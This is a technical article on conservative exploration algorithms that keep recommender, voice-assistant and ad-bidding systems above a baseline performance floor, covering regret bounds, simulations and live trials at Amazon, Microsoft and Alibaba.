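Suppose Zonlex tests one page with a mean of 0.6 and three with a mean of 0.4, and the observed averages match the true ones. Each weak page needs up to 1,600 trials and 8,000 baseline plays, so a page that turns out to be worse needs more baseline plays than one that turns out to be better. All four pages together need at most about 27,000 baseline plays, whether the run lasts for a million visitors or a hundred million. Over the same range, BudgetFirst's saving period grows from 140,000 visitors to about 1.4 million.

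The detailed version of the bound contains better news for companies whose current system is already good. If the baseline is almost as good as the best option, falling back to it costs little, and the price of the floor is small even with a tight tolerance. Yang and colleagues sharpened this point by replacing the second term with

$$\frac{K\Delta_0}{\alpha\mu_0(\alpha\mu_0+\Delta_0)},$$

up to logarithmic factors. This goes to zero as $\Delta_0$ does.

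No algorithm can entirely avoid the extra regret that the floor causes. Suppose either that all $K$ new options are worse than the baseline by a small amount $\Delta$, or that one of them is better by $\Delta$. To tell these cases apart, the algorithm must try each option at least about $1/(4\Delta^2)$ times, which loses a total reward of $K/(4\Delta)$ if they are all worse. Over $n$ rounds, the floor permits a loss of at most $\alpha\mu_0 n$. If $\Delta$ is smaller than $K/(4\alpha\mu_0 n)$, the floor doesn't allow enough trials to tell the cases apart. If one of the options was better, missing it for the whole run then adds regret of $\Delta n$, which can be as much as $K/(4\alpha\mu_0)$. This has the same form as the second term of the upper bound, apart from the factor $L$.

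The two bounds grow in the same way but differ in size. Wu and colleagues' formal lower bound has a much smaller constant than this sketch. With Zonlex's numbers, the floor adds less than two clicks to that formal bound.

### Simulations

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated data with a baseline mean of 0.5, one better option at 0.6 and three worse ones at 0.4. They averaged about 4,000 runs for each data point. With 10,000 rounds, Conservative UCB's regret rose above ordinary UCB's as the tolerance approached zero. With the tolerance fixed at 10%, its average regret per round came close to ordinary UCB's in long runs. A version that had to estimate the baseline's mean did only slightly worse than the one that was given it.

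These runs also show that the regret bound is of little use at this scale. Even with the tighter confidence formula, the bound for 10,000 rounds is about 6,500, while playing the worst option every time would give a regret of only 2,000. The floor guarantee doesn't have this weakness, because the algorithm enforces it with a check in every round. A manager can rely on the floor from the first day but would need simulations to estimate how much reward will be lost by keeping it.

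That check increases regret. Unbalanced MOSS, which doesn't track the budget, had much lower regret but broke the floor early on. Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, designed it to favor chosen options by giving options different confidence widths and subtracting a different penalty from each option's score. It also requires the length of the run in advance, and Wu and colleagues had to use the baseline's mean to tune it.

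Lattimore also proved that limiting regret relative to one option can increase regret relative to the others. If an algorithm's worst-case regret relative to one of $K$ options is $B$, then its worst-case regret relative to some other option is at least of the order of $nK/B$. An algorithm that never loses more than a fixed amount to the baseline, however long it runs, must therefore sometimes miss a better option almost entirely. He called the results "elegant, but disappointing", since a learner that sees the rewards of all options in every round can have this protection with almost no extra regret. A percentage floor adds much less regret because the permitted loss grows with the length of the run. Putting $B = \alpha\mu_0 n$ into his formula gives $K/\alpha\mu_0$, the same extra regret as before.

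*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff in simulations of systems that show two items at a time and learn from the user's preference. In one simulation, an unconstrained algorithm had a regret of 464.5 but stayed below the floor for about the first 190 rounds, starting at 86% of the baseline's total. The conservative version had 2.69 times the regret and never fell below 101% of the baseline. Playing only the baseline led to 2.47 times the conservative version's regret.

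Two details weaken this as evidence of safety. The running total counts only the better of the two items in each round, so a harmful item doesn't lower the total if it appears beside a good one. The researchers also used earlier simulated runs to tune the conservative algorithms for the lowest regret that kept the floor. A platform would have to tune in a simulator too, and the result would depend on how closely the simulator matched its users.

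### When rewards follow no fixed pattern

Conservative UCB assumes that each option has a fixed mean reward. The adversarial setting drops that assumption and allows any sequence of rewards between 0 and 1, including the worst possible one for the algorithm in use, so past averages are no guarantee of the next reward. Wu and colleagues use a simpler test, which adds up the rewards the company has received so far and counts the next trial as zero. If the total would still be above the floor, an ordinary adversarial algorithm picks the option; otherwise the company plays the baseline. This guarantees that the company stays above the floor, as long as the baseline's reward is constant and known.

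The added regret grows with $1/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$ instead of $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, which is 400 instead of 20 for Zonlex. With four options, the regret bound is informative only after roughly 300 million rounds, when it drops below the number of rounds. Wu and colleagues left open whether a better algorithm or a better proof could improve the bound.

The test is also useful in the ordinary setting. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) combines it with standard algorithms for options with fixed means, and proves that the extra regret doesn't grow with the length of the run. The method can need far fewer baseline plays than Conservative UCB. If the old page always gave a reward of exactly 0.5 and 60% of visitors clicked on a new page, it would need only about twenty on average, compared with about 2,000. The difference arises because the company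 knows what it has earned, whereas Conservative UCB has to estimate what each option earns on average.

The assumption about the baseline fits a web page poorly, because each visitor either clicks or doesn't. Du and colleagues can relax it to allow a random reward with a known minimum above zero, but for a single visitor the minimum is zero. Zonlex could come closer to meeting this condition by treating an hour of traffic as one round, since the old page surely earns something every hour, but it would then have to risk a full hour's revenue on each trial.

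*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, October 2026) presents DUET, an algorithm that protects a baseline in both settings without prior information about which one applies. It is for systems that choose a set of items, such as a page of recommendations, and observe the result for each item. DUET sends a share of the rounds to a learning algorithm and the rest to the baseline. When the baseline's estimated losses are far enough above those of the best fixed choice, DUET doubles the learner's share. When the learner's estimated regret exceeds its allowance, DUET doubles the allowance and restarts with a smaller share. The learner has therefore built up an estimated lead over the baseline before each increase in its share, and this lead offsets the risk of the increase.

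DUET's expected loss relative to the baseline grows only logarithmically with the number of visits. Suppose a site shows one item per visit, and its baseline shows every option to at least 1% of visitors. Over a million visits, DUET's expected loss is at most 62 clicks, while a 10% floor would allow a loss of 50,000. But over the first 100 visits, DUET's limit is 36 clicks and the floor's is only 5, because DUET gives half the traffic to the learner from the first visit. The manager of Zonlex, who worries about the first month's cash, may prefer the floor. DUET's limit also applies only to the average over many runs, so a single run can lose much more.

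The baseline must already show every option some of the time, a condition that Hu and colleagues proved is necessary in general. If the baseline never shows some option, an algorithm whose loss relative to the baseline grows only logarithmically must sometimes miss nearly all the benefit of a better option. An earlier algorithm in *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) limits this loss to a constant in expectation, but its baseline must also show every option.

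Zonlex's old page doesn't meet this condition. The company could define a new baseline that shows each of the four new pages to 1% of visitors and the old page to the other 96%. This would risk up to 4% of its revenue, which is within a 10% tolerance, but DUET's guarantee wouldn't cover that part of the loss.

DUET's learning guarantee is much weaker in practice than its safety guarantee. Even if the unspecified constant in its adversarial regret bound were 1, the bound would become informative for this site only after several trillion visits. The algorithm may well do better than its bound, but Hu and colleagues give only a proof and run no simulations to show how quickly it learns.

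### What the proof assumes

Conservative UCB's guarantee assumes that each option's mean reward is fixed, but for keeping the floor, a change in the baseline's mean matters more than a change in another option's. If a new page gets worse over time, its falling rewards enter the budget, and the algorithm soon returns to the old page, which is the baseline. But the budget doesn't reflect how much better than usual the old page would have done while the new one was shown. Suppose a holiday raises the old page's click rate from 0.5 to 0.7 while the new page stays at 0.6. The true floor rises to 0.63 per visitor, but the algorithm still compares the new page with 0.45, so it records a surplus while breaking the floor.

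The proof also requires extreme rewards to be at least as rare as under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Clicks easily meet this condition, but purchases may not, because a few customers place very large orders. If the standard deviation is ten times as large, the confidence intervals must be ten times as wide, and the algorithm needs about a hundred times as many trials to reach the same precision. The figure of 0.45 for a first trial also assumes that a new page's average reward can't be negative. A page that leads to refunds or fraud can lose more than that, and the algorithm doesn't count harm that never appears in the reward.

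The algorithm needs feedback from each decision before it makes the next one. If customers take a week to decide whether to buy, it has no results for any trial from the past week. The company can stay safe by counting those trials as worth nothing, but then it needs nine baseline plays for each one, however good the page is. If a trial leads to a complaint or a canceled subscription months later, the company would count it as a success until then.

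Finally, the fallback must work whenever the algorithm needs it. *SHPRR* (2026) studies a learner that can't play the baseline at all, as when a company has already switched off its old system and keeps only its average performance as a standard. More often the baseline still exists, but exploration has changed the conditions it runs in. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that an exploratory policy can lead to states in which even the baseline performs badly. A bandit model has no such states because it treats each round as a fresh start, but a visitor who has lost money through a bad recommendation, or has stopped trusting the site, is still affected when the old page comes back.

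## Personalised choices and a baseline that is itself uncertain

Conservative UCB learns about each page separately and looks for the one that does best on average. Most platforms have thousands of items and choose differently for each visitor. A news site with 1,000 articles and 100 types of reader would have 100,000 separate averages to learn, each starting from a lower bound of zero. The baseline is also harder to estimate, because it is usually a recommender that chooses differently for each visitor too, and a single average click rate doesn't show what it would earn from each of them.

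### One set of weights for everyone

A contextual bandit receives information about the visitor before it picks an item. In the linear version, $d$ numbers called features describe each pairing of a visitor and an item, such as whether the article's topic matches what the visitor usually reads. As in the model used by Lin and Moothedath, the expected reward is a weighted sum:

$$r = \langle \theta^*, \phi \rangle = \theta^*_1\phi_1 + \dots + \theta^*_d\phi_d,$$

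where $\phi$ is the list of features and $\theta^*$ the list of unknown weights. The weights are the same for everyone, so a click by one sports fan improves the estimates for all sports articles. An article that nobody has seen can therefore start with a useful estimate.

The confidence bounds become a confidence set, which contains all the weights that are still plausible given the data:

$$C_t = \left\{\theta : \|\theta - \hat\theta_t\|_{V_t} \le \beta_t\right\}, \qquad V_t = \lambda I + \sum \phi\phi^\top.$$

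Here $\hat\theta_t$ is the current best estimate, and $V_t$ adds up the features of past choices, plus a constant $\lambda$ that keeps the estimate stable. The radius $\beta_t$ depends on the noise, the number of features and the accepted failure probability $\delta$. The set is narrower in directions with more data. Suppose each article is either local news or sport, and the site has shown 10,000 local stories and 100 sports stories. With clicks as rewards, weights of total size at most 1 and $\delta = 0.01$, the estimated click rate could be off by about 0.036 for local news and 0.36 for sport.

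### CLUCB

Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues use this set in their CLUCB algorithm, from *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*. In each round, the algorithm does the following.

1. For every item, it finds the highest reward that any weights in the set would give, and picks the item with the highest such value as its candidate.
2. It adds the candidate's features to $z$, the summed features of all its earlier choices other than the baseline's.
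3. It finds the weights in the set that make the reward for this sum as low as possible, and adds the baseline's rewards from the rounds in which it played the baseline.
4. It shows the candidate if the result still meets the floor, and otherwise the baseline's item.

The test in the last step is

$$\min_{\theta \in C_t} \langle \theta,\, z + \phi \rangle + \sum_{\text{baseline rounds}} r_b \;\ge\; (1-\alpha) \sum_{\text{all rounds}} r_b,$$

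where $r_b$ is the expected reward of the baseline's item for the visitor in that round. This version assumes that the company knows $r_b$.

CLUCB applies a single worst-case set of weights to the whole history, whereas Conservative UCB assumes that every option is at its own lower bound at once. In the linear model, weights that make sport look bad may have to make local news look good to fit the same data, in which case the two can't both be at their worst.

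With probability at least $1-\delta$, the set contains the true weights in every round, so the floor holds throughout. This assumes that rewards are a weighted sum of the chosen features. For example, if the features capture how the layout that fails for people who use screen readers works with a screen reader, the algorithm can learn to show these visitors the old page, because that raises its reward. Otherwise, it averages them in with everyone else and keeps showing them a page they can't use.

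Personalisation also affects which visitors the algorithm experiments on. Visitors with unusual features have wider ranges around their predicted rewards, so their upper bounds on untested items are higher. Once the budget is large enough, the algorithm will tend to experiment more on them than on typical visitors.

### How long the baseline might have to run

CLUCB plays the baseline only a limited number of times, however long the run. If $n$ is that number, the published theorem gives

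$$n \le 1 + 114\,d^2\,\frac{(B\sqrt\lambda+\sigma)^2}{\Delta_l+\alpha r_l}\left[\ln\frac{64\,d\,(B\sqrt\lambda+\sigma)\,D}{\sqrt{\lambda\delta}\,(\Delta_l+\alpha r_l)}\right]^2,$$

where $B$ limits the size of the weights, $D$ limits the size of the features, and $\sigma$ measures the noise. The baseline's expected reward is always at least $r_l$, and it always trails the best item by at least $\Delta_l$.

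The bound is about 31 million rounds with ten features, $B\sqrt\lambda + \sigma = 1$, $D = \lambda = 1$, $\delta = 0.01$, no gap between the baseline and the best item, and $\alpha r_l = 0.05$. The last value is Zonlex's 10% tolerance applied to a click rate of 0.5.

Even this figure is too low, because the theorem omits a factor of $1/(\alpha r_l)$. The last line of its proof bounds $\alpha r_l n$, so the bound on $n$ itself is twenty times as large, about 630 million rounds. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) includes the factor when it quotes the result. A site with a million visitors a month would need 52 years to reach 630 million rounds. Bandit theory still treats this number as a constant, because it doesn't grow with the length of the run.

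Both figures are upper bounds and are poor estimates of how long the baseline will actually run. Kazerouni and colleagues simulated 100 items with four features each and used the tenth-best item as the baseline. CLUCB first stuck to the baseline, then started to catch up with the unconstrained algorithm within 40,000 rounds, sooner when the tolerance was looser. It never fell below the floor in the first 1,000 rounds, while the unconstrained algorithm did in many of them. The bound is more useful as a guide to what prolongs the use of the baseline. Doubling the number of features roughly quadruples the bound, and so does halving the tolerance when there is no gap.

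### Less caution for the same floor

Garcelon and colleagues, then at Facebook, investigated why these algorithms fall back so often. They simulated a version of Conservative UCB that could check the floor against the true means, which no real system can do. Its regret was almost as low as ordinary UCB's, so in this simulation nearly all of Conservative UCB's extra regret came from underestimating how well past choices had done, rather than from the floor itself.

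Their algorithm, CLUCB2, makes two changes. (Kazerouni and colleagues had used the same name for their version for unknown baselines.) It starts from the rewards the system actually received and subtracts an allowance for luck, whereas CLUCB reconstructs past rewards from pessimistic weights. The allowance doesn't depend on the number of features, and is about 360 clicks after 10,000 trials with clicks as rewards and $\delta = 0.01$. With weights and features of the same size as in the earlier example, CLUCB can subtract up to 690 clicks for ten features and nearly 2,000 for a hundred.

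The other change is that CLUCB2 tests every item and picks the most promising one that passes, whereas CLUCB tests one candidate and returns to the baseline if it fails. Suppose the floor is 0.45 clicks per visitor and the budget is 0.2 clicks. Article A might earn anything from 0.1 to 0.9, and article B from 0.4 to 0.8. Showing A could use 0.35 clicks, which exceeds the budget, so CLUCB would show the baseline's article. CLUCB2 would show B, which would use at most 0.05 and may well be better than the baseline.

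The researchers tested CLUCB2 on simulated problems and on Jester, a public dataset of joke ratings.

- With ten simulated options and a tolerance of 5%, it cut regret by more than 51% compared with Conservative UCB. Using received rewards was enough for a 43% cut by itself, and the wider choice for 12%. These figures come from the problem, out of 70, where the improvement was smallest.
- With 30 simulated items and 100 features, the cut compared with CLUCB was 38%, and nearly all of it came from the wider choice.
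- On Jester, with a tolerance of 1%, regret was less than half of CLUCB's.

The Jester test used 40 jokes that 19,181 people had all rated. In each run, the algorithm tried to learn one person's taste over 100,000 rounds, with simulated noise added to the ratings. The test used realistic preferences but not realistic behavior, since nobody would read 100,000 jokes from a list of 40. The theoretical case for preferring CLUCB2 is also modest, because its regret bound improves on CLUCB's by at most a constant factor.

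Another version has to meet the floor only at checkpoints, such as a manager's weekly review. Between reviews, it can risk the clicks above the floor that the baseline would earn before the next one. With Zonlex's figures and 100,000 visitors to go, that is 5,000 extra clicks for exploration. Regret falls as the checkpoints get further apart, but the total can drop below the floor in between. The dates also have to be at least partly predictable. If the manager might check at any moment, the algorithm has to be as careful as before.

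### Charging twice for the same error

If the company doesn't know the baseline's expected reward for each visitor, the algorithm has to estimate the baseline's reward as well as its own. Kazerouni and colleagues compare a lower bound on the reward from the algorithm's choices with an upper bound on what the baseline would have earned in their place. This maintains the performance floor, but it can make the algorithm far too cautious.

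In *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, published in September 2026, Qinchuan Cheng illustrates the problem with a candidate that is identical to the baseline. Suppose that the data put the click rate of both between 0.4 and 0.6, and that the tolerance is 10%. Separate bounds compare the candidate at its worst with 90% of the baseline at its best:

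$$0.4 - 0.9 \times 0.6 = -0.14.$$

The test therefore subtracts 0.14 clicks from the budget for showing the visitor exactly what the baseline would have shown. Because the two click rates are equal, showing the candidate actually adds 10% of that rate to the budget, which is at least 0.04 clicks. Using separate bounds counts the uncertainty twice, because the test uses a low value of the rate for the candidate and a high value for the baseline.

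Items that only resemble the baseline have the same problem. Suppose a new page differs from the old one only in the color of a button, which might change the click rate by between −0.01 and +0.03. In the worst case, the new page's click rate minus 90% of the old page's is $-0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.03$, so the page is safe to show. Bounding the two rates separately gives $0.39 - 0.54 = -0.15$, which would rule the page out.

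Cheng's method bounds the difference directly. It subtracts $(1-\alpha)$ times the baseline's features from the candidate's, then finds the weights in the confidence set that are worst for the resulting difference. Any error that affects both items mostly cancels out. An extended version also re-estimates the value of all past choices as new data arrive, so that pessimistic estimates from the early rounds don't permanently reduce the budget.

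Cheng simulated 200 rounds with five features and a tolerance of 5%. Each round had 32 candidates, all fairly similar to the baseline. Each run started with 20 earlier observations, either of varied items or only of the baseline.

| Test | Fallback rate after a varied history | Fallback rate after a baseline-only history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate bounds | 88.2% | 94.1% |
| Separate bounds, past choices revalued (modelled on Kazerouni and colleagues) | 81.6% | 83.8% |
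| Difference bounded directly | 19.4% | 91.8% |
| Difference bounded directly, past choices revalued | 0.5% | 12.1% |

The last column is closer to what most companies face, because their logs come mainly from the system they already run. These logs contain little information about untested items, and bounding the difference barely helps unless the algorithm also re-estimates the value of its past choices.

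None of the four methods broke the floor in 256 runs per setting, whereas an algorithm without a floor broke it in 16.4% of the runs that started from a baseline-only history. Cheng points out that zero failures in 256 runs is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1.2% in any one setting. The simulations also matched the method's assumptions, with linear rewards, fixed weights and a known level of noise.

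### When users only compare

*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, October 2026) proves that CLUCB's floor test can fail completely when users only choose between two items. Comparisons reveal only differences in appeal, so if every item on a site became equally more appealing, users would make the same choices as before. Even unlimited data might therefore not show how appealing the items are overall. CLUCB needs a lower bound on that overall level. Without a good one, it can keep rejecting new items forever, even if the company knows exactly how appealing the baseline is.

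Each item's score is therefore its probability of beating the best item available to that user. The best item scores 0.5 by definition, which gives the algorithm a fixed reference point. The floor applies to the running total of the higher score in each pair.

Falling back to the baseline has to change too. If the algorithm showed the baseline's item next to itself, the user's choice would be random and carry no information, so the algorithm pairs that item with one it is still testing. This lets it keep learning, but the user sees an item under test even when the algorithm has used up its budget for experiments.

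Caution increased regret moderately in a simulation with ten features, 50 items and a tolerance of 5%. The conservative algorithm had 1.39 times the regret of the unconstrained one, a smaller increase than with more general preferences. It never fell below 99.1% of the baseline's total, while the unconstrained algorithm fell to 83.9% and stayed below the floor for about 100 rounds. Always showing the baseline's item led to 3.5 times the conservative algorithm's regret. The percentages are averages over 50 runs, so single runs may have dipped lower.

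The figure of 1.39 comes from a simulation in which the conservative algorithm used confidence ranges one-twentieth as wide as the proof requires, so it doesn't show the regret under the proven guarantee. With the full width, the algorithm would have fallen back to the baseline more often and probably had a good deal more regret. A platform that used the narrower ranges would get the lower regret but would have only the simulations as evidence that the floor holds.

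### The record on live users

No published report of a conservative bandit of this family running on live users has turned up, though a company could easily run one without announcing it. The evidence for the algorithms above comes from proofs, simulations and tests that replay recorded ratings of jokes and films. In 2018, *Conservative Exploration using Interleaving*, which extended the idea to ranked lists of recommendations, described bandits in general as "not widely adopted" in production, but some were already running by then. Agarwal and Langford, of Microsoft Research, reported that clicks on the news site MSN.com rose 26% when a system based on contextual bandits began choosing articles for individual readers in January 2016.

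Amazon came closer to a live test of conservative exploration with its voice assistant, Alexa, which must decide which of thousands of services, called skills, should handle a request. Kachuee and Lee (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Self-Learning in Conversational AI Systems*, limited how far each retrained version could depart from the current one. They measured the overlap, or replication, by

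$$\mathcal{R} = 1 - \tfrac12 \sum_a \left|\Pi_{\text{new}}(a) - \Pi_{\text{old}}(a)\right|,$$

where $\Pi(a)$ is the probability of choosing skill $a$. If the old version picks one music service 90% of the time and another 10%, and the new version changes this to 80% and 20%, replication is 90%.

Engineers can set a different replication range for each kind of request. One configuration, tested offline, required at least 99% replication for shopping, home automation and notifications, but only 80–95% for general knowledge questions. The upper limit of 95% forces the new version to try something different on at least 5% of those questions.

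The live test required 99% replication for every kind of request. It ran for a week with about 6 million customers, half of them in the treatment group. The new version matched the old one's decisions 99.11% of the time and increased reward, which Amazon calculates from measures of user satisfaction, by a statistically significant 0.19%. In a separate week, an earlier method with the same target reached 98.13% replication and had no detectable effect on reward.

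Unlike the limit in a conservative bandit, this one applies to changes in behavior rather than to reward, and it is soft, because training penalizes departures but nothing blocks them afterwards. The new method had 38% fewer violations than the earlier one but did not eliminate them.

A strict version of Amazon's limit would still guarantee a floor, without the confidence set or linear model that CLUCB needs. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and at least 99% of decisions stay the same, the average reward can fall by at most 0.01, even if every changed decision earns a reward of 0. The limit also restrains changes whose harm never appears in the reward, which a reward floor can't do. But because the baseline moves with each launch, the limit permits gradual drift, and a hundred updates of 1% each could in principle replace all of the original behavior.

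Microsoft's Personalizer, a cloud service that chose content for other companies' websites and apps, had a more cautious starting phase called apprentice mode. Microsoft says the service always returned the choice that the customer's existing system had made, while its own model learned to imitate those choices. According to *Configure the Personalizer learning behavior*, rewards didn't affect training in this mode, so the model couldn't discover anything better than the baseline.

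Apprentice mode was therefore a fallback with no exploration, and the risk began when the customer switched it off. Microsoft recommended doing so once the model matched the existing system 60–80% of the time, though its configuration guide gave 75–85%. At a 70% match, about 30% of all choices could change on the day of the switch, compared with about 1% in Amazon's test. A high match shows that the model has learned to copy the old system, but it doesn't limit how much users might lose from the choices that differ.

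Microsoft stopped letting customers create new Personalizer resources on September 20, 2023, and scheduled the service to be retired on October 1, 2026. It advised customers to move to learning-loop, an open-source project.

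## Exploring live in advertising auctions

When software explores in an advertising auction, it spends an advertiser's money. On a shopping site such as Alibaba's Taobao, an auction decides which ad fills each space on a shopper's screen. Advertisers can't judge every space themselves, so they use automatic bidding. They set a budget, usually daily, and perhaps a target such as a maximum cost per sale or a minimum return, and the platform's software bids in every auction for them.

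For each ad space, the software predicts the value of showing the ad, for example the probability that the shopper buys something. It bids this value multiplied by a number it controls, the bid level. With a bid level of 20 yuan and a 1% chance of a sale, it bids 0.2 yuan. The winner typically pays the runner-up's bid. Every 15 or 30 minutes, the software resets the bid level based on the time and money left. If the level is too high, the budget runs out by noon, and if it is too low, some of it remains unspent at midnight.

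Money that the bidding software spends in the morning is not available in the evening, and a bandit algorithm does not account for this. Engineers therefore train the software with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that accounts for how each choice affects later ones.

### Ten policies in a simulator

Engineers long let bidding software learn by trial and error only in simulators, because random bids in live auctions can quickly use up an advertiser's budget. The simulator replays the advertiser's past auctions, and the software wins whenever its bid beats the recorded price.

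Mou and colleagues argued that this replay differs too much from the real auctions. At Alibaba, a rough scoring stage narrows about a million advertisers to about a hundred, and a precise stage then picks the winner. The rough stage produces too much data to simulate, so the replay covers only auctions in which the advertiser reached the precise stage. If the software bids higher in the simulator, the replay omits the extra auctions it would have entered in reality. The replay also keeps the recorded prices fixed, although real prices depend on everyone's bids.

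They showed the harm from these gaps by testing ten bidding policies both in a simulator and live. The simulator score is the value a policy won as a share of the most it could have won with perfect hindsight. The live result is the change in performance in an A/B test.

| Rank in the simulator | Simulator score | Live result | Live rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.912 | −2.5% | 9 |
| 2 | 0.873 | +3.1% | 6 |
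| 3 | 0.866 | −3.2% | 10 |
| 4 | 0.866 | +1.2% | 7 |
| 5 | 0.859 | +4.3% | 2 (tied) |
| 6 | 0.856 | +4.3% | 2 (tied) |
| 7 | 0.854 | +4.4% | 1 |
| 8 | 0.843 | −1.5% | 8 |
| 9 | 0.843 | +3.6% | 5 |
| 10 | 0.811 | +3.8% | 4 |

The policy that ranked first in the simulator came ninth out of ten with real advertisers. The simulator's top four policies averaged −0.35% live, and the other six averaged +3.15%. The correlation between the two rankings is about −0.46, though with only ten policies that could be chance. The simulator still has some use as a filter. According to Mou and colleagues, a score below 0.7 can indicate a poor policy, but a score above 0.8 doesn't guarantee a good one. All ten of these policies scored above 0.8.

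### A zone around the current bid

Mou and colleagues therefore built SORL (sustainable online reinforcement learning), which learns from real auctions. Harm to an advertiser builds up over time, when the software bids too high for a long stretch and uses up the budget on expensive sales, or bids too low for a long stretch and leaves the budget unspent. For this reason, SORL doesn't classify single bids as safe or unsafe.

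The safety rule therefore applies to the whole day:

$$V(\mu_s) - V(\pi_e) \le \epsilon_s.$$

Here $\mu_s$ is the policy already running, $\pi_e$ is the exploring policy, and $V$ is the expected value a policy wins in a day. Mou and colleagues set the allowed loss $\epsilon_s$ at 5% of $V(\mu_s)$. Unlike a cumulative floor, this rule allows the total to fall further behind during the day, as long as it recovers by the end.

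To follow the rule, SORL needs a bound on the damage a changed bid level can do. If the software raises the level slightly for one time step, it wins some spaces that it would have narrowly missed, either because the rough stage would have screened it out or because a rival would have outbid it. Mou and colleagues assume that each yuan of increase adds at most $k_1$ spaces of the first kind and $k_2$ of the second. If a space is worth at most $v_M$, the value won in that step changes by at most $(k_1+k_2)v_M$ per yuan.

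The extra wins also use up money. Each costs at most $p_M$, and the proof assumes that having one yuan less changes the value of the rest of the day by at most $k_3+k_4$. Adding both effects gives the most that the day's value can change per yuan of bid level in one step:

$$L = (k_1+k_2)\,\bigl[v_M + \gamma(k_3+k_4)\,p_M\bigr],$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

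SORL then allows only bid levels within a distance $\xi$ of the one the current policy would choose. It explores for a window of $\Delta T$ consecutive steps and follows the current policy for the rest of the day. Each exploring step can lose at most $L\xi$, so, leaving the discount aside, the whole window can lose at most $L\xi\,\Delta T$. Setting this equal to the allowed loss gives the width of the zone:

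$$\xi = \frac{\epsilon_s}{L\,\Delta T}.$$

Suppose the current policy wins 200 sales a day at a bid level of 20 yuan, so the allowed loss is 10 sales. Suppose also that changing the level by one yuan for 15 minutes can cost at most half a sale. Doubling the exploration window then halves the zone:

| Exploration window | Steps | Permitted change in bid level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 hours | 8 | ±2.50 yuan |
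| 4 hours | 16 | ±1.25 yuan |
| 24 hours | 96 | ±0.21 yuan |

Within the zone, SORL picks bid levels at random but favors those that the policy in training rates highly. Engineers then train a new policy on the results, use its ratings to guide the next round, and repeat. The zone stays centered on the original policy, so exploration can't gradually drift away from it, as it could under Amazon's limit on changed decisions.

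### What the bound depends on

The guarantee depends on $L$. If the true value in the example is one sale per yuan instead of half a sale, the same zone allows a loss of 10%, not 5%. Engineers have to estimate $L$ from logs, and it may rise during a big promotion, when many more shoppers are online. Mou and colleagues set $\xi$ to 0.1 in their live trials but give no values for $k_1$ to $k_4$, so readers can't check whether 0.1 satisfies the formula. A conservative bandit also depends on assumptions, but it widens its exploration as evidence comes in, while SORL's zone stays the same width.

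The proof also needs a stronger assumption than the one Mou and colleagues state. They assume that the total number of spaces won is at most a constant times the bid level, but the proof needs the number of additional wins to be at most a constant times the increase in the bid level. If a rival bids the same amount per unit of value for a thousand spaces, bidding just above that level wins all thousand at once. The stated assumption can still hold in this case, but the stronger one doesn't. The proof also approximates the effect on the rest of the day with a straight line, so the limit it gives is approximate even when the assumptions hold.

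The discount makes the promise weaker for sales late in the day, though an advertiser presumably values them as much as early ones. The simulations used a factor of 0.99, so a sale in the last of 96 steps counts for less than 40% of one in the first. The live trials used 0.999, which raises this to about 91%.

The zone covers only data collection. After each round, engineers put the newly trained policy into an A/B test, where it can choose bid levels outside the zone. Those tests also put real budgets at risk. Live losses among the ten policies reached 3.2%.

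### The trials on Taobao

In simulation, exploration always reduced value by less than 5% compared with the current policy. Mou and colleagues also guided exploration with seven policies of different quality to test whether bad guidance would break the 5% limit. The largest loss was 3.52%.

SORL ran on Taobao between April 28 and May 26, 2022, collecting data from 10,000 advertisers. In a separate A/B test on 1,300 advertisers, its exploration reduced sales by 1.83%, compared with 3.32% for plain random exploration in the same zone. The 1.83% is an average across advertisers, so some could have lost far more. If the test recorded about 8,000 sales per group, as other tests of similar size did, the true average effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 5% to a gain of about 1%.

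A/B tests on 1,500 advertisers compared the newly trained policies mainly with USCB, an established bidding method trained in a simulator.

| Training round | Sales, compared with previous policy | Sales, compared with USCB | Spending, compared with USCB | Cost per sale, compared with USCB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (existing data only) | +3.2% | +3.2% | +1.1% | −2.0% |
| 1 | +0.7% | +3.4% | +2.4% | −0.9% |
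| 2 | +0.5% | +3.6% | +2.5% | −1.0% |
| 3 | +1.0% | +3.8% | −0.2% | −3.8% |

The paper's main table labels the comparison with the previous policy as a comparison with the original safe policy, but the appendix reports the same figures as tests against the previous round's policy.

All four policies did better than USCB, and the advantage is probably real. The evidence that live exploration improved them is much weaker. Most of the gain appeared in round 0, which used only data from the existing policy. In rounds 1 to 3, each new policy beat its predecessor, by 52, 40 and 88 sales respectively, with about 8,000 to 9,000 sales in each group. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 130. If those gains were all real, the lead over USCB should have grown to about 5.3%, but it reached only 3.8%.

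### Checking the day's total instead

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024), another team that included Alibaba engineers, soon looked for a less restrictive method. In *Trajectory-wise Iterative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Auto-bidding*, they describe the right width for SORL's zone as "intractable to determine" and object that the zone blocks good bids as readily as bad ones.

Their method, SEAS (safe exploration by adaptive action selection), checks each exploratory bid level against a forecast for the day. It adds the value won so far to the value it expects if it uses the exploratory level now and a safe policy for the rest of the day:

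$$\sum_{u<t} r_u + Q(s_t, a_e) \;\ge\; (1-\epsilon)\,J_s.$$

The first term is the value won so far, $Q$ is the forecast, and $J_s$ is the safe policy's expected total. If the sum meets the floor, the software explores; otherwise it uses the safe policy's bid level. For example, if the floor is 950 sales and a campaign has made 520 by noon, the software may try a bid level forecast to bring 440 more, but not one forecast to bring 410.

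This resembles the budget check in a conservative bandit, except that it also counts sales the campaign hasn't made yet, so it depends on the forecast of those sales. Li and colleagues note that a forecast that is too low doesn't break the floor. If the forecast is too high, the software may explore when it has no surplus above the floor, and results can then fall below it.

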